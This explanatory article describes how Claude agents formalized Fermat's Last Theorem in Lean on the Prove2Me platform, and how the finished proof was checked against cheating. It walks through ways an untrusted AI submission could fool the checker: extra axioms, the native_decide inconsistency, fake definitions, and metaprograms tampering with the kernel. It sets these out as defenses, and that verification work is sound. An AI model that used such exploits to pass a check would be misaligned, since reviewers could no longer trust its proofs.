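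This works because cards never change. If an agent could edit `even_of_even_square` after others had used it, their sketches might stop working. The design also avoids most recompiling, because a sketch uses only the statement on an imported card and isn't affected by a new proof of that card. An agent proving the first card doesn't need to download or compile the second.

An agent that can't prove a card directly can write a sketch that reduces it to several easier cards, and other agents can do the same with those. The cards form a graph where each card points to the cards its proof imports. The open cards at the edge of the graph, which the agents called leaves, are the work available at any moment. Anthropic's agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, so they did not have to remember the state of the whole project. The graph must not contain a cycle, because then two unproved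 cards could each rest on the other. The recheck after the run had to rule out such cycles.

When an agent disproves a card, nobody can repair it. The agents have to publish a corrected card and write a new sketch for every card that relied on the old one. This takes more work than editing a file, but it prevents unnoticed changes to statements that other agents' proofs rely on.

The descriptions in ordinary language make the cards searchable. The platform instructs agents to search before publishing anything and to reuse a suitable card if one exists. Contributors earn credit for proving a card and for publishing one that later proofs import. In an ordinary project, the person in charge also publishes a list of milestones, the main intermediate results, so that agents do not formalize the same lemma in several incompatible ways. Agents also post progress and lessons in a channel.

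### An example: the sensitivity conjecture

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Each of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube can be labelled with a string of n zeros and ones, so that two corners are neighbours if their labels differ in exactly one place. One can choose half of the corners so that no two are neighbours, for example those with an even number of ones. Huang proved that any choice of more than half the corners includes one with at least √n chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other four, since √3 ≈ 1.73. Huang's theorem settled the sensitivity conjecture, an old question about functions of zeros and ones.

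The proof-sketch for this theorem imports three main lemmas. One is about a matrix Aₙ with a row and a column for every corner of the cube. Huang built it up from smaller ones, starting with A₁, which has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere:

```text
A_n  =  [ A_(n-1)      I      ]
        [    I      -A_(n-1)  ]
```

I is the identity matrix. The entry for two corners is 1 or −1 if they are neighbours and 0 if they are not. In Aₙ², the minus sign makes the off-diagonal blocks cancel, and the result is nI. Every eigenvalue of Aₙ is therefore √n or −√n. The eigenvalues add up to 0 because the diagonal of Aₙ is all zeros, so half are √n and half are −√n.

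The second lemma is Cauchy's interlace theorem. It implies that if one deletes k rows and the matching k columns of a symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. Keeping only the chosen corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows and the matching columns of Aₙ. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is therefore at least the (2ⁿ⁻¹)th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ, which is √n.

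The third lemma is that the largest eigenvalue λ of such a matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours of any corner. The proof takes an eigenvector x for λ and a corner v where x has its largest absolute value. Then λ·x(v) is a sum of terms ±x(u) over the neighbours u of v. None of these terms is larger in absolute value than x(v), so v has at least λ neighbours. The three lemmas together imply that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

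The sketch also imports a small lemma connecting the entries of Aₙ with the neighbours on the cube. Its conclusion is that n is at most the square of the number of neighbours, which avoids the square root. An agent working on Cauchy's theorem needs no knowledge of cubes, and other projects can reuse the result. Contributors completed this project too. The faulty lemma mentioned earlier, which lacked a condition for a boundary case, was in a different branch of it.

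### The run of 7 to 17 August 2026

Anthropic launched the successful attempt in the early hours of 7 August. A program based on Claude Code coordinated dozens of Claude agents. The agents ran on an unreleased general-purpose research model, which Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

By the end, the agents had proved about 30,300 cards, of which the final theorem uses 29,511. The files contain about 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without the boilerplate. Anthropic counts about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the individual proofs, an average of 18 per card. Some proofs were far longer than average, including one of 7,300 lines that Claude submitted on 16 August and the platform accepted on the first try.

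| August 2026 | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 7 | Existence of the additional primes that Taylor and Wiles used to compare R and T |
| 8 | No rational points of order 19 on elliptic curves with rational coefficients (a case of Mazur's theorem); the switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5; about 2,100 cards proved |
| 11 | Irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod p representation |
| 12 | More than 10,000 cards proved |
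| 14 | The central step of Ribet's level lowering |
| 15 | All sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which connects modular forms with point counts, apart from one result they rely on |
| 17, 11:05 am | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, as far as needed |
| 17, 10:00 pm | Modularity lifting, level lowering and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The agents finished the results in a different order from the written proof because an agent can use a result before anyone has proved it. For example, the switch between primes was ready on the second day, nine days before the modularity lifting theorem it is used with. This is also why the last three results were finished in the same minute. The agents had already written the sketches connecting them, so when they proved the last open card, the platform could mark everything above it as proved within seconds.

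The agents were poor at predicting how long steps of the proof would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. On 16 August, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that it had labelled "weeks", and the step took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Estimates could also be too short. An agent had estimated "days" for a lemma about elliptic curves, but Claude noticed on 10 August that the lemma needed Ribet's level lowering, which the plan expected to take months. The agents nevertheless proved all they needed of Ribet's theorem within the following week.

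### Catching false statements

Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Much of this checking was ordinary calculation. On 8 August, Claude reviewed a card stating that the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15 has only three rational points, including the one at infinity. It confirmed that (5, 9) and (5, −10) are on the curve by calculating that both sides equal 90 at each point. It relied on known results for the claim that there are no others. Such a review makes it likely that a statement is true, but the statement still needs a proof.

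A false card could waste a lot of work, though it could not have made the final theorem wrong. At 10:10 am on 15 August, an agent found that a card was false as written. The agents corrected it and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm. Claude's note on this refers to "ed.3" of one card and "v6" of another, so the agents had probably replaced some statements several times.

Some errors were in plans rather than cards. Claude had planned to use the claim that certain functions have power series whose coefficients have bounded denominators. On 9 August another agent pointed out a counterexample, 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function whose series starts with 1/q. The counterexample's coefficients have denominators p, p², p³ and so on, which grow without limit. Claude gave up the plan, although the statement it was meant to prove might still have been true.

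Besides the lemma that a reviewer had "argued instead of computed", a second false lemma passed review on the last day, and an agent objected to it about an hour and a half before the end. Claude had approved an argument that concluded that two maps F and G are equal from rF = rG. The conclusion is correct if F and G both respect addition, but the lemma did not require that. For example, on an elliptic curve, let F leave every point P where it is and let G add a fixed point T of order 2. Doubling the results gives 2P in both cases, since 2T is zero, but F and G are different.

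Claude had confused this with a similar rule that is valid. If F(rP) = G(rP) for every P, then F and G agree everywhere, because every point of the curve (over the complex numbers, for example) is r times some other point. The invalid rule reverses the order of the two operations. Two and a half hours earlier, Claude had made the same mistake in another part of the proof and corrected it without help. This time it noted "Own-miss" and decided to post a correction.

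### What people contributed

People at Anthropic wrote no mathematics and no Lean during the run except the one-line goal. Peng occasionally gave instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and people sometimes offered encouragement. A human reviewer commented on which of Mazur's arguments the finished part had followed. The two sentences quoted in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* are Anthropic's examples of the instructions, not a complete list, although the article puts the human input at "two sentences".

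This is less supervision than Prove2Me normally requires, because the agents also reviewed the main intermediate results, which a person usually has to confirm.

People contributed much more before the run. Claude adapted only 106 of the finished proof's 60,474 files from the Imperial and regular-primes projects, but they include some of the foundations, such as part of the material on deformation rings. The whole proof builds on Mathlib, which has about 2.2 million lines. The ideas of the proof came from the published literature, which Claude often seems to have recalled from memory. In one excerpt, it tries to remember why the prime 5 needs special care in Taylor and Wiles's argument, goes through several half-remembered lemmas, and eventually works out the reason. People also built Prove2Me and decided to switch to it after the first attempts had failed.

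### What it cost

Buzzard, who has £1 million for five years, wondered on Xena whether Anthropic had spent more. Anthropic has published the number of output tokens but not the cost. Readers on Hacker News estimated $300,000 by multiplying six billion tokens by $50 per million, which they gave as the list price for Claude Fable 5.1. One of them thought this must be too high because of caching, but caching discounts only input that the model has already processed, and the estimate covers only output.

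Input can be the larger expense, as the textbook project shows. Its agents produced 561 million tokens of output but processed 83 billion tokens of input, about 150 times as many. The reason is that an agent works in turns, and at each turn the model goes through the whole conversation again. If every turn adds the same amount of text, T turns require the model to process

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

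times that amount. With caching, each repeated reading costs a tenth of the normal price, but storing new text costs extra, and the total becomes

0.1 × T(T + 1)/2 + 3T.

The average agent took about 55 turns, for which the first formula gives about 1,530 and the second about 320. Caching would therefore have cut the cost of input from $416,000 to about $86,000. Adding $14,000 for output gives Gloeckle and colleagues' estimate of $100,000 for the whole project, or about $200 per page. They did not record how much caching took place.

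If the FLT run had a similar ratio of input to output, it would have cost more than Buzzard's £1 million at list prices. That ratio is unknown, however, and Anthropic does not pay list prices for its own model. The $300,000 also leaves out the failed attempts, the computers that compiled the proofs, and salaries. The grant for Buzzard's project also pays for additions to Mathlib and a readable guide to the modern proof.

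Smaller projects can be very cheap for the people who run them. Chen and colleagues compare four that contributors completed on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026 with the textbook project:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Days | Agents | Models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook; not on Prove2Me) | 130,000 | 7 | 30,000 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $100,000 |
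| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 16 | 9 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (lecture notes) | 55,000 | 8 | 3 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $400 |
| Bandit algorithms (textbook) | 151,000 | 13 | 6 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $400 |
| Linear optimization (textbook) | 17,000 | 7 | 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 |

The costs are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Prove2Me made formalization hundreds of times cheaper. The $100,000 is an estimate at list prices per token, while the other figures are for consumer subscriptions at about $200 a month per person. One Hacker News reader reported using 11.6 billion tokens in 30 days on a plan that costs 150 Canadian dollars a month. If that is typical of heavy users, seven or eight such plans could have processed as many tokens as the whole textbook project. The numbers of agents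 are not comparable either, because most of the 30,000 were short runs that each attempted one small task, whereas an agent on Prove2Me could work for days.

The subscription figures do show that a few people can now afford to formalize a major theorem. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal subscriptions.

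### A better model or a better platform?

DAPLab regards the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The Next Web goes further, saying that the failed and successful attempts used the same model and that the platform was "the only variable". Anthropic's account does not support this. It does not identify the model used in the failed attempts, and the platform was not the only possible difference, since the successful run could use what the earlier ones had produced and the people in charge had seen what went wrong.

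The failed attempts make it likely that a proof of this size needs good coordination as well as a capable model. But the textbook project succeeded with an older model and ordinary shared files, so a smaller formalization does not need Prove2Me. Gloeckle and colleagues believed they could cut their costs to between a third and a tenth with the same model, mainly by avoiding wasted runs and tracking dependencies between tasks. If they are right, organization alone makes a large difference, but they had not tested this forecast.

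The projects in the table are too different to settle the question, because those on Prove2Me all used newer models than the textbook project and covered different mathematics. Efficiency is hard to compare for the same reason. The FLT agents produced about 460 tokens of output for each line of the finished proof, while the textbook agents produced about 4,300. This could be because a better model needed fewer attempts, because the platform was better, or because the FLT files contain a large amount of generated and repeated code.

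Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot separate the two explanations. They leave to future work an experiment that could, which would keep the model fixed and change only the system around it. A textbook would be more practical for this than Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would have to be one that nobody has formalized, because a newer model may have been trained on the published Lean code for the combinatorics book.

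## Checking the finished proof

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform compiles each card's proof separately, with imported cards included only as statements ending in `sorry`. Prove2Me had therefore confirmed about 30,000 claims of the form "if these statements are true, so is that one". Whether these claims together proved the theorem depended on the platform's records of which card relies on which.

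Such records can be wrong even if every file compiles. The graph of cards might contain a cycle, or two files might define the same name differently, so that the lemma one agent proved is not quite the lemma another agent used.

### From separate cards to a single build

The next morning, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 cards that the final theorem uses, from source and outside the platform. A Claude agent had described this recheck to the team the night before. The recheck had to confirm that each card's proof matches its statement and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and the cards it imports.

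In effect, each imported card counts as a temporary axiom. With the two cards about even squares from the previous section, this looks as follows:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom even_of_even_square (a : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ a * a) : 2 ∣ a

theorem four_dvd_square (a : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ a * a) : 2 * 2 ∣ a * a :=
  mul_dvd_mul (even_of_even_square a h) (even_of_even_square a h)

#print axioms four_dvd_square
```

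The last line makes Lean print a list that includes `even_of_even_square`. Any other card in the list would be a dependency missing from the platform's records.

The temporary axioms can all be removed if the graph of cards has no cycle, which the recheck also had to confirm. The cards can then be ordered so that each comes after the ones it uses. The first card uses no others, so it follows from the three standard axioms alone. The second can use only the first, so it also follows from those three axioms, and so on up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

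This reasoning is correct, but Anthropic carried it out with its own scripts, which could have bugs. It is safer to build everything as one Lean project, in which each proof loads the actual theorems it uses instead of copies of their statements. Lean then rejects circular imports and conflicting definitions. The agent had expected this to take about a week because the cards duplicated so much material, but the team had a single build a day after the recompilation. Anthropic set the build to fail if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom other than the standard three.

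A clean build of the proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. That is about 563 core-hours, so an eight-core machine with enough memory would need around three days. Buzzard remarked that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to build as Mathlib, which implies roughly 18 minutes for Mathlib on the same kind of machine.

The build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's. The step is short, because the two differ only in whether they call a number positive or nonzero:

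```lean
import Mathlib

example (flt : ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
      a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n) : FermatLastTheorem :=
  fun n hn a b c ha hb hc =>
    flt n a b c hn (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero ha)
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hb) (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hc)
```

The hypothesis `flt` is Anthropic's statement, and `Nat.pos_of_ne_zero` turns "a is not 0" into "a is positive". Deriving Mathlib's version from `flt` matters because the agents wrote thousands of their own definitions, some narrower than the usual ones. Mathlib's version uses none of these definitions, so the derivation would probably have failed if the final statement had used a narrow one.

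### What the three axioms assert

In Lean, the three standard axioms are as follows, with some technical details left out:

```text
propext            (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound         r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice   Nonempty α → α
```

For example, `propext` makes the statements "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" equal for any given whole number n, so Lean can replace one with the other anywhere. If r means "differ by a multiple of 7", `Quot.sound` makes 3 and 10 equal as numbers modulo 7. `Classical.choice` provides an element of any nonempty type α, without specifying which. Together, the three imply the law of excluded middle, and few mathematicians would object to any of them.

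The list of axioms is important because anyone can add an axiom. For example, after writing `axiom shortcut : FermatLastTheorem`, an author could "prove" the theorem with the single word `shortcut`. A `sorry` also appears in the list, because Lean treats it as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The list therefore shows both gaps and unwanted assumptions anywhere in the 13 million lines.

### A short "proof" with a fourth axiom

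The bogus proof by Trail of Bits, mentioned at the start, is a less obvious case. It depends on the two ways Lean can prove a statement by calculation. With the command `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself from the logical definitions, which is safe but slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as a new axiom. This is much faster, but the proof also relies on the compiler being correct.

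Trail of Bits found that the two methods disagree about the text function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new procedure for reviewing code. In the bogus proof, the same one-byte piece is empty according to `decide`, but according to `native_decide` it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof". The rest is a matter of logic:

```lean
theorem anything_follows (piece original : String) (P : Prop)
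    (logical : piece = "")           -- from the logical definition
    (compiled : piece = original)    -- from the compiled code
    (notEmpty : original ≠ "") : P :=
  absurd (compiled.symm.trans logical) notEmpty
```

This theorem is valid, and P can be Fermat's Last Theorem. But the hypothesis `compiled` is false, and its only support is the axiom that `native_decide` added. `#print axioms` lists that axiom after the three standard ones as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, a name that includes the theorem and the command it came from.

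The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, so it was probably in the version that Anthropic used for the published proof. The fault does not affect that proof, because using it in this way leaves an extra axiom, which would have made Anthropic's build fail. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement itself five days after the report.

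### Comparing the statement and replaying the proof

A clean list of axioms is not enough, because it gives no information about what the theorem means. The following file has no `sorry` and uses no axioms at all:

```lean
def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := True

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := trivial
```

It is legal as long as the file doesn't load Mathlib, which already has a definition with that name. It would be easy to spot in a two-line file, but harder among 60,474 files.

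Another problem is that Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean compiles the file. The commands that find proofs, such as `ring`, are metaprograms. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one could tamper with Lean's memory and, for example, add a theorem that the kernel has never checked. `#print axioms` runs in that process too, so its output would then be unreliable.

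The Lean FRO developed a tool called comparator to deal with both problems. It was meant for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs, where the organizers can't assume that a submission is honest. The tool needs a reference file, which contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof and must come from someone trustworthy, and the submitted solution. According to Lean's *Comparator*, it then goes through these steps:

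1. It compiles the reference file in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer, and exports the result as data.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes everything in the solution to Lean's kernel again.

The third step would catch the fake definition above. The last step, called a replay, doesn't run the metaprograms that produced the proof, so they can't interfere. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because they go straight into the computer's memory and a skilled attacker could exploit that.

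Anthropic ran comparator on the released files, with a reference file that loads only Mathlib. The tool confirmed that the statement matches the one in the reference file and that the proof uses no additional axioms, and the kernel accepted the entire proof again.

This result holds only if the sandbox, operating system and hardware work correctly, and the reference file and everything it loads are trustworthy. Users must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because a hostile file could change the reference file during compilation. Above all, the kernel must be correct, since a replay repeats any mistake the kernel makes.

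### A second kernel

Anthropic also checked the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, to reduce the dependence on Lean's own kernel. Nanoda accepted every definition, theorem and lemma in the proof. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, so the two kernels are unlikely to share an ordinary programming error.

The check used a version of nanoda that Anthropic had modified slightly to make it faster. Anthropic published the changes, so other people can inspect them, and says they don't alter the typing rules, which a kernel uses to decide whether a proof is valid. A mistake in a change meant only to improve speed could still affect the result of the check. For instance, programs often run faster by storing earlier results, and one of the kernel bugs described below was in code that does this.

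Lean has several other kernels. Slides from Lean (2026) list lean4lean, written in Lean itself, and nanobruijn, also in Rust. According to the slides, disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and then by how few valid ones they reject and by speed. Anthropic doesn't report running any of these other kernels on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

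### Checks by people outside Anthropic

Anthropic carried out all of the checks described so far. Buzzard then compiled the code himself and ran comparator, and wrote on Xena that "it checks out". He leads a competing project, so he had good reason to look for problems, and he knows both the mathematics and Lean very well. He used a large machine that Anthropic had given him access to, so his check still relied on the company's hardware, though not on its word. He doesn't mention nanoda, which is optional in comparator, so the nanoda result may rest on Anthropic's report alone.

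Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web. He asked an AI agent to find every line in the repository that was neither part of a definition nor part of a proof. He read all of the lines, about 100, and found that they defined a tactic, a small metaprogram that the agents had used for convenience. He concluded that the proof was very unlikely to depend on a hack, and that the code plainly developed the expected mathematics.

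This search was sensible because most known ways to make Lean accept a false proof need a metaprogram, but it could have missed one, since a metaprogram can be part of a definition or be run by a command inside a proof. A single false lemma among the 29,511 would be enough to cheat, so it isn't very reassuring that most of the code looks like real mathematics. The stronger evidence against cheating is that comparator and nanoda accepted the proof without running any metaprograms.

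Buzzard's rebuild appears to be the only complete one by an outsider reported by early December 2026, and no one seems to have reported a fault in the proof. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a false statement. People found several in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, mostly with the help of AI systems. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Exploiting it required a hostile metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used comparator.

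The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, one gets 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. It had no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

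The bug involved nested types, where a new type occurs inside another type that takes parameters. A harmless example is:

```lean
inductive Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged tag α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 7 Tree → Tree
```

A `Tagged 7 Tree` is a tree with the label 7, and the label isn't part of the stored data. To process the definition of `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Tagged 7 Tree` with a simpler auxiliary type that omits the 7, so the kernel never checked the 7. Someone could put a meaningless expression in place of the 7 and use that to prove a contradiction. Lean normally checks such expressions before they reach the kernel, so the attack needs a metaprogram that sends the definition to the kernel directly.

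nanoda did check this expression, but it had a different bug, in how it handled the names of types when a proof extracts part of an object. The "disproof" used an expression that Lean's kernel skipped and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The developers' account, quoted at length in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes the bugs as unrelated. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

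Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day. lean4lean had the same bug because its code for these types was translated from the official kernel. A second kernel is therefore most useful where its code was written independently of the first.

The table lists five soundness bugs that could affect even someone who replays a proof in a clean process. It is based on the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Lean 4.33.0 (2026) and Lean 4.34.0 (2026).

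| Fix released | Fault in Lean's kernel | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July (4.32.2) | No check of unused parameters in nested types | Not affected, but older versions had a bug that an attacker could combine with this one |
| 10 August (4.33.0) | Failure to recognize that certain types may turn out to be propositions | Recommended as protection |
| 14 September (4.34.0) | Equality test whose result depended on earlier tests | Rejected the false proofs |
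| 14 September (4.34.0) | Missing check when a proof extracts data from an object | Accepted the false proof |
| 14 September (4.34.0) | Overflow of a counter used to manage memory | Not affected |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models and reported them. The equality test bug came from an attempt to save time. The kernel can fail to detect that two expressions are equal, but it should never treat different ones as equal. It grouped pairs that had passed the test, so after matching A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal even if a direct test would have failed. The result could therefore depend on the order of the tests, and a carefully built input could turn this into a contradiction.

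The bug that nanoda shared is easier to understand. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. One can prove that some natural number exists by giving 0 or by giving 1, so if one could extract the number from the proof, the two equal proofs would give 0 = 1. The kernel is supposed to forbid extracting the number, but in unusual cases it skipped the check.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

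### Could a kernel bug affect the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem?

Claude's own assessment of the proof, written about two weeks after the run, mentions an upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. The recompilation and the first single build therefore probably used a kernel that still had the July bugs. Comparator and nanoda checked the released files, most likely after the upgrade, with a kernel that no longer had those bugs.

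It is less clear whether that kernel also had the September fixes. Version 4.34.0 came out ten days after Anthropic's announcement, but developers sometimes add urgent fixes to older versions. According to The Next Web, Buzzard said that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean and found no soundness problems in the version used. Either that version already had the fixes, or his remark was out of date when the release notes appeared.

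Even in the worse case, only one of the three September bugs could have got past both nanoda and Lean's kernel. According to the release notes, all three need deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code. An agent would have had to discover the bug during the run, build an exploit and hide it in a lemma, and the published excerpts show no sign that one did. An invalid proof is even less likely to have passed by accident, because the kernel almost always rejects a proof that contains a random mistake.

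The Collatz case shows that AI systems can help produce exploits of this kind, so it makes sense to repeat the check as kernels improve. Recompiling the source with a new version of Lean takes a lot of work because many files need repairs, but a kernel needs only the exported data. As long as the format stays compatible, a corrected nanoda or a future kernel can check the same export. One Hacker News reader wanted Anthropic to sign the repository cryptographically so that people checking it later could be sure which proof they were examining.

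### What must still be trusted

Another reader, in the discussion that jlebar (2026) started on Hacker News, asked whether the 13 million lines had just replaced one verification problem with another. To some extent they have, but the new problem is much smaller. People checking the result have to trust a few programs that many others use and test on other proofs, and those programs' dependencies, but not the agents, the tactics or Prove2Me. For example, Lean's kernel can use a library called GMP to calculate with large whole numbers. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results.

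Hardware errors are a smaller worry. A processor or memory chip can make an error during a six-hour build, but the error would have to make Lean accept an invalid step without causing a crash. The same mistake would also have to recur in the replay, in nanoda and in Buzzard's rebuild. Lean's axioms might in principle contradict each other, but they are only slightly stronger than the usual axioms of set theory, and a contradiction would be a problem for much more than this proof.

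Finally, someone has to read the statement of the theorem, which takes only a few minutes in this case. Comparator confirms that the statement matches the reference file, but not that the reference file expresses what Fermat claimed.

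## What can be reused from the proof

The checks on the finished proof establish that the Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but not whether the other 29,510 theorems are useful to anyone else. Comparator confirms only the meaning of the final statement, which contains none of the agents' own definitions.

### Why narrow definitions are safe but limit reuse

An intermediate definition can be unsuitable for general use without harming the final result. In this example, the author defines "prime number" too narrowly:

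```lean
import Mathlib

-- leaves out 2 and 3
def IsPrimeNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop := n.Prime ∧ 5 ≤ n

theorem odd_of_prime_number (n : ℕ) (h : IsPrimeNumber n) : n % 2 = 1 := by
  rcases h.1.eq_two_or_odd with h2 | h2
  · have h5 := h.2
    omega
  · exact h2

theorem odd_101 : 101 % 2 = 1 :=
  odd_of_prime_number 101 ⟨by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The name `odd_of_prime_number` suggests that every prime is odd, which is false for 2. Lean accepts the theorem because the definition of `IsPrimeNumber` excludes 2. The last theorem is still correct. Its statement doesn't mention `IsPrimeNumber`, so the definition doesn't affect its meaning. Applying the earlier theorem also required a proof that 101 meets the narrow condition. The two `norm_num` commands provide that proof, a step that would have failed for 2.

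The agents' definitions can't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem. But `odd_of_prime_number` can't be used as a fact about all primes, and its name may mislead anyone who relies on it.

Some theorems in the proof are even narrower because they are about a `FreyPackage`, which bundles a tidied-up counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem with its exponent. Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, no Frey package exists, so nobody can apply these results to an actual curve. Anyone who has the final theorem can prove any claim about Frey packages in a line or two. The original proofs may still be valuable if most of their steps work for other curves, but somebody would have to restate the results first.

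### Asher's audit

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Asher published a comparison of selected intermediate results with the papers they come from, mainly Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition. For each part of a paper, one AI agent compared the statements and constructions with the Lean source and listed what matched and what differed. A second agent checked the first agent's findings against both the paper and the code, questioned apparent mismatches and looked for Lean declarations that the first had missed. Asher used revision aa2d8b3 of the repository and cited each published result by number and page so that readers could check the comparison.

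Some Lean statements turned out to be close to the published ones. Others were special cases, or used different definitions whose connection with the published ones Asher could not find in the code. The definition of a modular elliptic curve is an example of the last kind. In Lean it is as follows, with added comments:

```lean
def IsModularModelOfLevel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  -- there is a cusp form f of weight 2 and level N
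  ∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2,
    -- that is a normalized eigenform
    f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧
    -- and for every prime p at which W does not degenerate
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → W.IsGoodPrimeFor p →
      -- and which does not divide N
      ¬ p ∣ N →
      -- the pth coefficient of f matches the point count
      ModularFormClass.qCoeff f p = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)

-- the same for some positive level
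def IsModularModel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∃ N : ℕ, 0 < N ∧ W.IsModularModelOfLevel N

-- the same for a curve with rational coefficients
def IsModular (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : Prop :=
  -- using some equation for it with whole-number coefficients
  ∃ W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ, W.IsIntegralModelOf E ∧ W.IsModularModel
```

A `WeierstrassCurve ℤ` is an equation with whole-number coefficients for a curve. `W.apOfModel p` is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p. A normalized eigenform is a form whose series starts with q and whose coefficients satisfy certain multiplication rules, such as a₆ = a₂a₃.

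The curve y² + y = x³ − x², which appeared earlier as an example of modularity, satisfies this definition with N = 11. The form is q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ + …, and the only prime the definition exempts is 11. At p = 5, for instance, the curve has 5 points, including the one at infinity, and 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 is the coefficient of q⁵. The condition `0 < N` is necessary because every prime divides 0, so at level 0 there would be no coefficients left to compare.

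Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modularity geometrically. Their Proposition 1.53 gives three equivalent properties of an elliptic curve E, any of which makes it modular. The conductor of E, written N, is a number whose prime factors are the primes at which E degenerates.

1. E is isogenous to A_f for a newform f on some congruence group.
2. E is isogenous to A_f for a newform f of level N.
3. There is a nonconstant map, with rational coefficients, from the modular curve X₀(N) to E.

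A newform is an eigenform that does not come from a lower level, and A_f is a geometric object constructed from f inside the Jacobian of a modular curve. Two elliptic curves are isogenous if there is a nonconstant map from one to the other that respects addition. For the example curve, A_f is the surface X₀(11) itself, which has one hole and is the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20. A map of degree 5 takes it to y² + y = x³ − x².

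The Lean definition is stated in terms of numbers, while Darmon, Diamond and Taylor use maps between curves. Mathematicians know that the two definitions are equivalent. The Eichler–Shimura congruence leads from the maps to the numbers. For the converse, one can use Gerd Faltings's 1983 theorem that elliptic curves with the same point counts modulo almost all primes are isogenous. Asher did not find a Lean theorem that connects the two definitions. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem apparently doesn't need one, because its later steps use the matching form and not the map. Someone who wants the map, for example to construct rational points on a curve from points on X₀(N), would have to formalize the connection first.

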